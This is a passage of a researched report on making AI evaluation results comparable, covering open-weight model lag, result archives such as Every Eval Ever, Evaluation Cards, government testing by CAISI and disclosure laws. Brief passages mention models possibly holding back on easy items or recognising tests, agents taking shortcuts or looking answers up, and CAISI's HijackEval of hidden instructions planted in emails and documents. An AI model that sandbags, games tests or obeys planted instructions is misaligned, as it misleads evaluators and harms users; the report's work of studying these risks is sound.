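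- **Odd patterns.** *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that a model that fails easy items and passes much harder ones is behaving unexpectedly, even if its total is ordinary. A model of ability 1 should fail an item of difficulty −2 about 5% of the time. Failing 4 of 10 such items would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. The cause may be a broken item or a refusal, or the model may be holding back, so someone has to read the transcripts.
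- **New kinds of failure.** A severe act that the old version never committed deserves investigation even if it happens once, because no realistic number of trials would make its rate statistically significant.

A pass on all of these still leaves open whether the new version behaved better or only recognised the test more often.

### How far open-weight models trail

A series that includes both open-weight and closed models can express the gap between them as time. If $t(s)$ is the date on which a group of models first reached score $s$, then:

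$$\text{lag}=t_{\text{open}}(s)-t_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

A lag in months is easier to use than a gap in points. For example, a government can use it to judge how long it has to prepare before a capability becomes freely downloadable. Four analyses from 2026 estimate the lag: Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which uses Artificial Analysis scores; Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a cybersecurity version of the ECI; Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*; and Dborin's blog post *Prediction*.

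| Source | Series | Month in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis scores | December | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |
| Barry | ECI for cybersecurity | October | 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 |
| Mozilla | General ECI | September | About 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Fit to METR's time horizons | September | 4.4 months |
| Dborin | Average of 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks | June | Just under 5 months |

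The best open-weight model was thus about three months behind on general ability in December and at least six months behind on cybersecurity in October. A developer of open models may have put more work into coding than into hacking, and a single ability score would not show this. The two estimates also concern different models two months apart, so some of the difference may arise because Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than GLM-5.3. The cybersecurity figure is the relevant one for decisions about cyberattacks.

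The trend in Dborin's analysis depends heavily on the choice of series. The lag on Artificial Analysis's headline index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on December 3, 2026. But the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had hardly changed, so Dborin doubted the straight line. Raschka put the lag on December 3 at 93 days.

Converting a gap in points into months is also risky. Mozilla gives Epoch AI's average gap as 8 ECI points, or about four months. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for leading models, 8 points would be almost seven months. Mozilla's other estimate is based on closed models having a time horizon 1.74 times as long as that of open models, which is 0.8 of a doubling. In Mozilla's fit, the closed models' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is 4.4 months. With METR's November doubling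 time of 3.6 months, the same ratio would mean a lag of 2.9 months. Reading the dates directly off the series, as in the formula above, avoids the conversion.

The dates are also uncertain. The 90% interval for o3's ECI is 3.2 points wide, almost three months of progress at 14 points a year, so estimated lags of three and four months could easily reflect the same true lag. The series may also understate the lag, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to benchmarks. Testers could check this by running new items that neither group has seen on both the open-weight models and the older closed ones.

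## Recording and publishing results that others can compare

Once a developer withdraws a model, every later comparison with it depends on what earlier testers saved, and a table of scores is rarely enough. Hugging Face had to investigate why LLaMA 65B had two different MMLU scores. Listing the harness and its version next to each score would have pointed to the cause.

### What to store with each score

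Most entries in this table would settle a dispute or explain a result described in earlier sections:

| What to store | Dispute it would settle |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot, and the model name in each reply | Whether a model got worse or a different one took over its name, as at Together AI |
| Host, dates and fingerprint | Whether a low score came from the model or from a host that cut answers short |
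| Versions of the harness, benchmark and software libraries | Why LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 in one place and 48.8 in another |
| Full prompt as the model received it | Whether an agent failed an AssistantBench task or got conflicting instructions |
| Temperature, reasoning effort and output limit | Whether GPT-5.4 ran at medium effort or extra-high |
| Scaffold and tools, with versions | Whether Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.4 by 10.6 points or 2.4 |
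| Limits on time, memory, spending and internet access | Why Anthropic's Terminal-Bench scores didn't match the leaderboard |
| Grader's version, rubric, input and decision | Whether Claude Opus 4.5 failed tasks on CORE-Bench or the grader was too strict |
| Errors, retries and missing trials | Whether a model chose to order nothing or its calls never went through |
| Result of every trial on every item | Whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o on MMLU was chance |
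| Transcripts | Whether a model solved a task or found the answer online |

Kirgis and colleagues report that the CORE-Bench grader accepted too narrow a range of answers, which lowered Opus 4.5's result by 17%. They recommend logging the grader's input as well as its verdict.

Every run produces a result for each item, but testers routinely discard these results once they have an average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of such results with 10.7 million answers from 444 models. One test in the archive, bAbI Task 15, is supposed to measure simple deduction with questions such as "Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice, so what is Emily afraid of?" When the researchers grouped items on which the same models tended to do well, items with the same answer mostly ended up together. All 240 items with the answer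 "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 "wolf" items fell into another. The models therefore differed partly in which animal they tended to name, and an average score would have hidden this.

Stored results also need protection against unnoticed changes. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) recommends an automatic check that blocks a release if a file is missing, a checksum has changed, or a number in the paper doesn't match the stored value. *ClawProBench* (2026), a test of agents on workplace tasks, keeps first runs, reruns and unresolved failures separate, so a successful rerun can't silently replace a failed first attempt. Its released files leave out login details and the names of folders on the testers' computers.

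### Every Eval Ever

Testers who save everything still save it in incompatible formats. Every Eval Ever, from Batzner and colleagues, is a common format for results and a public database that anyone can add to. Each record covers one run of one model and has five blocks:

1. **Source:** who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and whether the contributor ran it or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard.
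2. **Model:** its name, and the host or local software that ran it.
3. **Settings:** temperature, output limit and so on, plus tools and sandbox for agents.
4. **Results:** the score, its uncertainty and how to read it. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, and poor on a coding test.
5. **Items:** an optional file with each prompt, answer and grade, or the full exchange if the model was an agent.

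Converters translate saved results from HELM, LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect into this format, and contributors have written others for public leaderboards. A converter can introduce errors. For example, if the one for LM Evaluation Harness finds no numeric score for an item, it records a zero and marks the answer wrong.

Records are permanent. To correct one, a contributor adds a new record, and the two are linked to each other. A retracted record stays in the database with a flag and a reason, so people can still repeat earlier analyses that used it. The maintainers don't decide which of two valid runs is right. Both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores are valid under these rules, because the harness is listed in each record. These procedures are untested, since nobody had disputed a record when Batzner and colleagues described them.

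By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results in 31 formats, covering 2,273 benchmarks and 22,235 models. The model count is too high because "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appear as two models. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the model's price. They assume 20 tokens per answer, far fewer than a reasoning model writes.

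Many records lack the facts needed for a comparison:

| Fact | Share of rows that give it, averaged over the 31 formats |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Host | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Output limit | 23% |

These averages give each format equal weight. If each row counts equally instead, only about 2% of rows name the host, because the largest sources almost never include it. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports the 2% for hosts next to "less than 25%" for temperature. This makes hosts look far worse documented, although the two are about equally poorly documented when averaged the same way.

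Some of the missing facts may exist elsewhere. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and a paper's appendix can include a temperature setting that the database lacks. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting at all. A record should therefore distinguish "not recorded" from "not adjustable".

### Repeating fourteen HELM benchmarks

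Batzner and colleagues also used the format to check whether old results could be reproduced. They reran three open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the grades with HELM's published ones item by item. They paired the items using a checksum of each prompt and its correct answer, which worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Most grades agreed, and they traced the main mismatches to three causes.

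The three combinations that couldn't be paired all involved Entity-Matching, where the model judges whether two shop listings describe the same product. Both sides had 1,000 items with identical numbering, but not one item was the same. HELM builds a table of product pairs and draws a fixed random sample of rows. A newer version of pandas, a library for handling tables, put the rows in a different order, so the same draw picked different pairs. Pairing the items by number would have compared unrelated questions without raising an error.

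On a reasoning test called SyntheticReasoning-Natural, HELM's published answers from Pythia were blank and scored zero, while a new run using a local copy of the model produced text and earned some points. HELM's settings end an answer at the first line break. In the original run, which went through Together AI, every answer began with a line break, so HELM recorded them all as blank. The published zeros therefore don't measure how well Pythia reasons.

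**Random sampling.** On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the grades matched for each model. HELM runs this test at a temperature of 1, so answers vary. If a model has a chance $p$ of getting an item right, two independent runs agree on it with probability:

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

At $p=0.04$ the expected agreement is 92%, so chance could explain the result. But two unrelated models that each got 4% right would also agree 92% of the time, so high agreement on a very hard test is weak evidence that two runs used the same model. The runs also differed in that HELM's file holds one answer per question, while the new run kept five.

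Some smaller differences remain unexplained, mostly in Pythia's answers. Batzner and colleagues could see the blank answers in the common format, but they had to go back to HELM's own files and code to find out why they were blank. A converted record therefore can't replace the original logs. Pairing by checksum also fails when two harnesses word the same question differently, because this checksum covers the whole prompt. Testers can avoid this by storing a separate checksum for the original question.

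### Evaluation Cards

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present a website that warns readers about problems with a score. The website, built on top of Every Eval Ever, merges different spellings of a model's name and adds descriptions of the benchmarks. It shows whether the basic settings are known, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports give a different score. Researchers can see which fields are missing, while policymakers get the same warnings in plain language.

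The last of these checks takes all the scores reported for one model on one benchmark and metric. It raises a flag if:

$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{lowest score}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}>0.05$$

The site applies the rule to scores from different organisations and to scores that one organisation produced with different setups, and it lists the settings that differ. It would flag LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, which are 14.9 points apart.

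A single threshold for every benchmark ignores random error. Suppose a model scores 77% on GPQA-Diamond, and half the variance in its question scores comes from its answers changing between runs. Two identical single-trial runs would then differ by more than 5 points about one time in ten. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, a 4-point gap would not be flagged, even though it would be more than ten times its standard error. Scores can also agree by accident, as LLaMA 7B's did in HELM and the early EleutherAI harness. Two scores are therefore not necessarily comparable just because the gap between them isn't flagged.

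In June 2026 the site covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 by another count in the same paper). Reuel and colleagues found that:

- 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked the temperature, the output limit or another basic setting. For agents, none gave the plan or limits of the run.
- For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, developers' entries gave none of the basic settings. Outsiders' entries gave 16.6% of them.
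- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation.
- Only one party had reported the score for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark.
- In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the threshold.

The first figure overstates how much others can repeat, because rerunning a test takes far more than the temperature and output limit. The last figure, 52%, is alarming but rests on few cases, and some of the disagreements may come from mistaken matches. When Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each kind, their software handled 98.3% of model names correctly but only 77.4% of benchmark names. In one of their examples, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models from 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have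 tested different sizes.

Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Readers often can't find out why such scores differ, because 202 of the 213 GPT-5 results on the site are listed without a basic setting.

### Publishing transcripts and protecting items

Outsiders need the items and transcripts to find broken tasks, unfair graders and answers that models looked up, but publishing them risks contamination. Developers may also object that transcripts reveal trade secrets or private information.

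*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing test items can help against contamination, because developers can only remove items from their training data if they know what they are. For developers who don't want to remove them, the paper accepts keeping items secret, giving access to verified researchers, or releasing items after a fixed delay.

Testers already use several compromises:

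- **Blocking bots.** Epoch AI publishes the prompt, answer and score for each question in an online viewer, and visitors must solve a CAPTCHA to get in. This stops the programs that collect training data but not a person who copies the text. It also can't protect questions that are available elsewhere, and there are copies of GPQA-Diamond on Hugging Face.
- **Marked copies.** *EA-Graph* (2026), a study of coding agents, makes its methods and overall results public but gives the test material and answers only to people who ask with a good reason. Each copy contains a different canary string, a unique sequence of characters. If a model later reproduces the string, the researchers know that the material leaked and from whose copy. A leak goes unnoticed if someone removes the string first.
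- **Frozen secret items.** *ClawProBench* keeps 68 scenarios apart for its final test and records their checksums. It recommends replacing scenarios over time and retiring any that leak.
- **Blind tests.** PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a 2026 programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, starting with models that handle images and text. This protects the items best but, as with Gray Swan's private scenarios, rules out outside checks.

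Checksums also make delayed release more trustworthy. A tester can publish the checksum of the secret items on the day of the run and the items themselves two years later. Anyone can then confirm that the tester hasn't changed them.

A tester who keeps the items private can still publish a table that identifies each item by an arbitrary number and gives every model's grade on it. Readers can use the table to compare two models item by item and to spot items that strong models fail and weak ones pass. They would still need to see an item to find out what is wrong with it. Kirgis and colleagues propose a public register of the known faults in each benchmark, because these findings are now scattered across papers, blog posts and social media.

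### A sample record

An entry in Every Eval Ever shows the basic details to record. The company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA-Diamond in April 2026 and recorded the harness and its version, the software that ran the model, the copy of the dataset, and the score of 0.8434 (167 of 198 answers correct).

The record below is a more detailed, invented example. It covers one model in the common setup of the software-repair comparison, with 345 tasks and three trials of each. Three trials never produced a score, so the pass rate for all 1,035 trials could be from 59.6% to 59.9%. Where the tester couldn't learn a value, the record gives the reason.

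```
SOURCE
  Tester             Example Institute, independent of the developer
  Record             7f3a0192; replaces no earlier record
  Protocol           repair-test 2.1.3, common setup, fixed 2026-09-28

MODEL
  Requested          example-lab/model-a-2026-09-14
  Name in replies    Same in every reply
  Host               Developer's own endpoint, no intermediary
  Dates of run       2026-10-05 to 2026-10-08
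  Fingerprint        Checked hourly, no change
  Retirement date    Not announced

SETTINGS
  Code               Harness, adapter and all libraries: lock file 9c41e7a
  Prompt             Full text saved, checksum 51d0...
  Temperature        Host's default; value not published
  Reasoning effort   High (developer's default)
  Output limit       64,000 tokens per reply
  Scaffold           mini-SWE-agent, revision b20f6d1, command line only
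  Limits per trial   3 hours, $6, 8 GB guaranteed, 24 GB maximum
  Internet           Off
  Safeguards         On, as in the released product

GRADING
  Grader             Hidden tests 2.1, run in a separate sandbox
  Known repairs      345 of 345 passed
  Empty answers      0 of 345 passed

RESULTS
  Trials             1,035 planned, 1,032 scored
  Missing            3 (sandbox failed after 3 restarts)
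  Restarted          21 (18 host errors, 3 sandbox errors)
  Out of time        58, graded on the work left behind
  Refusals           4, counted as failures
  Passes             617 of 1,032 (59.8%)
  Standard error     2.6 points, tasks grouped by repository
  Shortcuts found    2 passes; 59.6% if counted as failures
  Cost               $1,985

ITEMS (one line of 1,035)
  Task 204, trial 2  Fail; 412,000 tokens; 71 minutes; agent stopped
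                     by itself; task checksum e8a3...

ACCESS
  Public             This record and the grade for every trial
  On request         Tasks and transcripts, with a marked copy for each user
  Checksums          Published 2026-10-09
  Corrections        None
```

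## Who may test, on what terms and under which rules

Anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026, and CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, finished an assessment 22 days later without sending any requests to Z.ai's servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. To measure the full abilities of those two models, CAISI used versions without some of the safeguards in the public products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can supply such versions, so other testers need their cooperation to repeat that part of the comparison.

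### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | Who pays | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, such as OpenAI | Full access to their own models, usually only public endpoints for rivals' | The company | Whatever it chooses |
| Government institutes, such as CAISI and AISI | Some unreleased models, by voluntary agreement, often with fewer safeguards | Taxpayers | What the agreements and the government allow |
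| Non-profits, such as Epoch AI and METR | Mostly released models, and some unreleased ones | Mainly donors | Results on released models freely, results from early access on agreed terms |
| Commercial testers, such as Artificial Analysis | Mostly public endpoints | Customers, who may include developers | Its own results, subject to its contracts |

CAISI has unusually wide access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards.

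Access doesn't guarantee that the public sees the results. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story. CAISI still released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, but in August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The centre, since renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

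Non-profits and commercial testers have less access but more freedom to publish. Epoch AI can publish its results for a released model without asking the developer, but it needs the developer's agreement to test the model without its safeguards.

### Treating every developer's model alike

The June executive order asks participating developers to let the government test certain models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them. If one developer allows 30 days and another allows three, testers will probably tune the first model more, which would raise its best-effort score. They can avoid this by limiting tuning by the number of trials instead of days. They also need to repeat the common-setup test after release, since a developer may change a model before releasing it.

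Terms of access can change the test. By default, Anthropic requires outside tests of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run offline. If another developer allows internet access, a tester who uses it will give the two models different tests. The simplest solution is to apply the strictest developer's rules to every model. This makes the comparison fair but may leave out the abilities the tester most wanted to measure.

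Safeguards need more than one setup. CAISI distinguishes between system-level safeguards, such as filters that run alongside a model, and model-level safeguards, which are refusals that the model learned in training. It used them as follows:

| Purpose of the test | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure ability | System-level safeguards off | As downloaded |
| Measure safeguards and security | System-level safeguards on, as for the public | As downloaded |

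Both kinds of test left the model-level safeguards in place, so a model that refused some hacking tasks could still score below its true ability. GLM-5.2 is unlikely to have lost many points to refusals, because it refused none of the 10 exploit-development tasks in CAISI's safeguards test. The setup suits a government that wants to know what each model could do if misused. It is less useful to a company choosing a security tool, because it can't normally buy the versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 that produced the ability scores.

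Sometimes the fairest approach uses the same procedure for every model but lets its content differ. CAISI's HijackEval measures whether an attacker can take over an agent by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model using a development set, picked the most successful attack of each kind, and measured its success on a separate test set. A real attacker would also choose the attack to suit the model. Using the same attack on every model would mostly show which models had learned to resist it.

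Prompts from a developer are harder to handle fairly. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI doesn't say whether it gave the prompt to every model. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on the three mathematics tests, close to the other models, and a drop of 5% would have put it last on all three. If only GLM-5.2 received the prompt, CAISI compared its best-effort score with the other models' common scores.

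### Keeping test items and models secret

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model on its own servers, so its private test items never reached either Chinese company. It queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, which meant sending the items outside its own servers. If any of those items were used in training, the models whose hosts received them could gain an advantage over several years. An agreement not to keep or train on the items reduces the risk, but the tester cannot easily check that a company is following it.

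Google DeepMind (2026) described a technical alternative in August, which it calls double-blind evaluation. The test runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory outsiders can't read. In outline, such a test has four steps:

1. The developer encrypts the model and the tester encrypts the questions.
2. The enclave loads a program that both sides have inspected.
3. The hardware issues a signed statement identifying the program. Each side checks the statement and then releases the key to its own data.
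4. The program runs the test and returns only what both sides agreed to release.

This method hides Gemini's parameters from the tester and the questions from Google. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small earlier trial in which a biology dataset stayed with AISI while Anthropic supplied an open model as a stand-in for its own. The trial used enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips, and OpenMined, a non-profit, believes it was the first practical test of such enclaves between two organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced a joint research project on methods of this kind.

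An enclave keeps the questions secret, but the tester still has to know which model is inside it. One way to check is to compare a fingerprint of the model in the enclave with one from the public endpoint. The tester also needs the enclave to return the transcripts with the score.

### How accurate are developers' own scores?

Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own results for one model from each of eight developers:

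| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
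| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. The Mistral score came from an outside tester and Mistral endorsed it, so it isn't really self-reported. Six of the other seven published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven are 1.1 points higher on average. If developers' errors were equally likely to go either way, six or more of the seven would be higher about one time in 16.

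Epoch AI's test could also miss a real gap of 2 or 3 points, because its standard errors include uncertainty from the choice of questions, even though both sides used the same questions. But the table rules out large exaggeration for these models on this benchmark.

Epoch AI's comparison of developers' GPQA-Diamond scores with its own doesn't rule out discrepancies on other models or tests. It included only each developer's best model among those Epoch AI had tested, which left out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where Anthropic's score was 10 points higher than Epoch AI's. GPQA-Diamond is also a simple test that leaves little room for choices about how to run it. Agent benchmarks leave much more, and developers do run them differently. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, then used all 500 for Claude 4 and removed one of the tools.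 It averaged 5 trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 tasks. Each of these scores can be accurate without being comparable to the others.

GLM-5.2 shows another way accurate scores can mislead. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics exam, partly to check that its copy of the model was working. Z.ai also claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. But on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 60.7%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

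GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench and by 12 on the public SWE-bench Verified. Contamination is one possible reason for the difference, because Z.ai's developers can't have trained on PortBench. But the evidence for it is weak, because the 7-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The benchmarks also measure different skills. PortBench tests rewriting programs, and SWE-bench Verified tests repairing them.

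Developers can also choose which tests to report. Z.ai published no results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI tested all three and found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. Checking Z.ai's published scores would not have revealed this.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large developers had tested several private versions of a model there and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

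Choosing the highest-rated of 27 versions inflates the score even when all are equally good, just as picking the luckiest of several prompts does. If each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputed parts of the study. It replied that every developer was free to submit more versions, and that one developer's decision to test more didn't make the ranking unfair to another. Giving every developer the same permission answers the charge of favouritism, but whoever can afford to build the most versions still has a statistical advantage.

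Fresh votes on the released model would remove the part of its advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from tuning to voters' tastes, because voters would still prefer the tuned version. Publishing the number of private versions next to each score would at least let readers judge how much selection there was.

### What official guidance asks for

Four recent projects from government bodies deal with comparisons in different ways. All of them are voluntary:

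| Guidance or programme | Status | Approach to comparability |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks | Draft, January 2026 | One aim of a protocol, along with realism and controlling costs |
| The International Network's best practices | Published July 2026 | The same scoring for every model, with prompts and settings that depend on the purpose |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) | Launched July 2026 | The same hidden data and metrics for every model |
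| NIST AI 200-2, the "TEVV-Athlon" | Draft, August 2026 | Each organisation designs its own assessment |

NIST took comments on its January draft of AI 800-2 until March 31, and guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited that draft in July. The Network has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, so its advice has broad support. However, the guidance doesn't cover tests of agents or safeguards, where differences in setup matter most.

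To detect a badly served model, the Network also advises testers to compare early results on the exploratory set of 2 to 5 items with the developer's published score. If a model normally gets 77% right, its score on five items has a standard error of 19 points, so this check would catch a complete failure but not a 10-point drop caused by a bad setting. Running a full public benchmark, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, is a much better check.

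NIST's AITE comes closest to one common test for many developers. According to *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST acts as a neutral host. Data providers contribute an unreleased dataset and a task, and model providers submit models, which NIST tests in the order they arrive. NIST will publish each model's name and score with a measure of uncertainty. Anyone who accepts the rules can take part, and NIST protects both data and models as controlled government information.

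The programme is still very small. It began with tasks on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, with results from only one model, so it could not compare models. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests but gives no dates for the programme's four phases (NIST, 2026). It warns against expecting similar performance on other data. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay out.

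NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes the opposite approach to AITE by helping each organisation build a test for its own needs. A hospital and a bank would get more relevant answers, but their scores wouldn't be comparable. The two approaches can work together if each organisation adds its own tasks to a small common set.

### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Network, it requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test supports its conclusion), external validity (the conclusion holds in real conditions) and reproducibility (someone who repeats the test gets consistent results). Reproducibility makes a later comparison possible, but these requirements don't oblige anyone to make one. A developer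 could meet all three with one test for this year's model and a completely different one for next year's.

Three US states have passed laws on large AI developers:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.
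- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reports that it will require published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours.
- **Illinois's SB 315** will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in a state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

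None of these duties requires developers to repeat the same test on each new version or to use the same test as a competitor. California comes closest because it requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model. But developers set the contents of the assessment in their own frameworks, so consecutive reports may describe different tests. Regulators who want comparable results could require developers to run the previous version's tests once on the new version, alongside any new ones.

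Federal testing is harder for outsiders to judge. The June order creates a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models the government asks to see early. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government has good reasons to keep the hacking tasks secret, but it could still publish the benchmark's version number, the number of tasks and the rules for changing them. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether two models were held to the same threshold.

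### Who decides when a test changes

Whoever controls a shared test can change the ranking by changing its items, grader or weights. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard for identifying powerful models and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models while the government keeps the final decision. These centres depend on the Defense Department for money rather than on AI developers, so the proposal protects better against pressure from companies than from the government.

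Critics similarly worry that the government could alter or soften CAISI's findings to suit the industry, because officials have asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that three senior CAISI officials were to report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing reports.

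The centre's mandate creates a conflict of its own. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre evaluates models from the US and its adversaries, and works to ensure US dominance of international standards. A reader in Beijing might reasonably doubt its verdict on GLM-5.2. CAISI's detailed account of its settings helps, because it lets anyone rerun the public benchmarks on the downloaded model, but outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, which produced the least favourable comparison with Anthropic's models.

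Non-profits can have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and answers. Many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know this at the time. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open, and it set aside some problems that OpenAI couldn't see. Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict, but hidden problems are more useful because a developer's score on them can be compared with its score on the rest.

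Sometimes a test has to change because an outside company withdraws something the test depends on. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether language models steer home buyers by race, and found that the test would stop working if the grader model's provider retired that model. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) asks for a plan to replace the grader. It is safest to switch while the old grader is still available, because both graders can then grade the same saved answers from every model.

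A few rules would make changes of any kind easier to trust:

- Let developers report faults in items, but leave the decision to people with no stake in the ranking.
- Announce changes to the test in advance, and run the old and new editions side by side on several models.
- Publish results that are bad for a funder on the same schedule as good ones.

Euro NCAP, which has rated the safety of new cars independently since 1997, offers a precedent. It has made its crash tests harder several times and says that ratings from different periods are not comparable, so manufacturers know that a five-star car from one period might not earn five stars in the next.

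### One platform or several

A common platform saves money. At the Harbor study's average price, adding one model costs about $37,500. If four institutes each added it separately, they would spend $150,000, and their results might differ because their setups did. With one platform, they could share the results and spend the other $112,500 on new items or more models. Developers would also have to meet only one set of technical requirements.

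The main danger of a shared platform is that everyone makes the same mistakes. CAISI, AISI and Epoch AI already use Inspect for many of their tests. If a fault in Inspect cut off one model's answers, all three might report the same low score, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Results from separate platforms would be more likely to differ, which would prompt someone to look for the fault.

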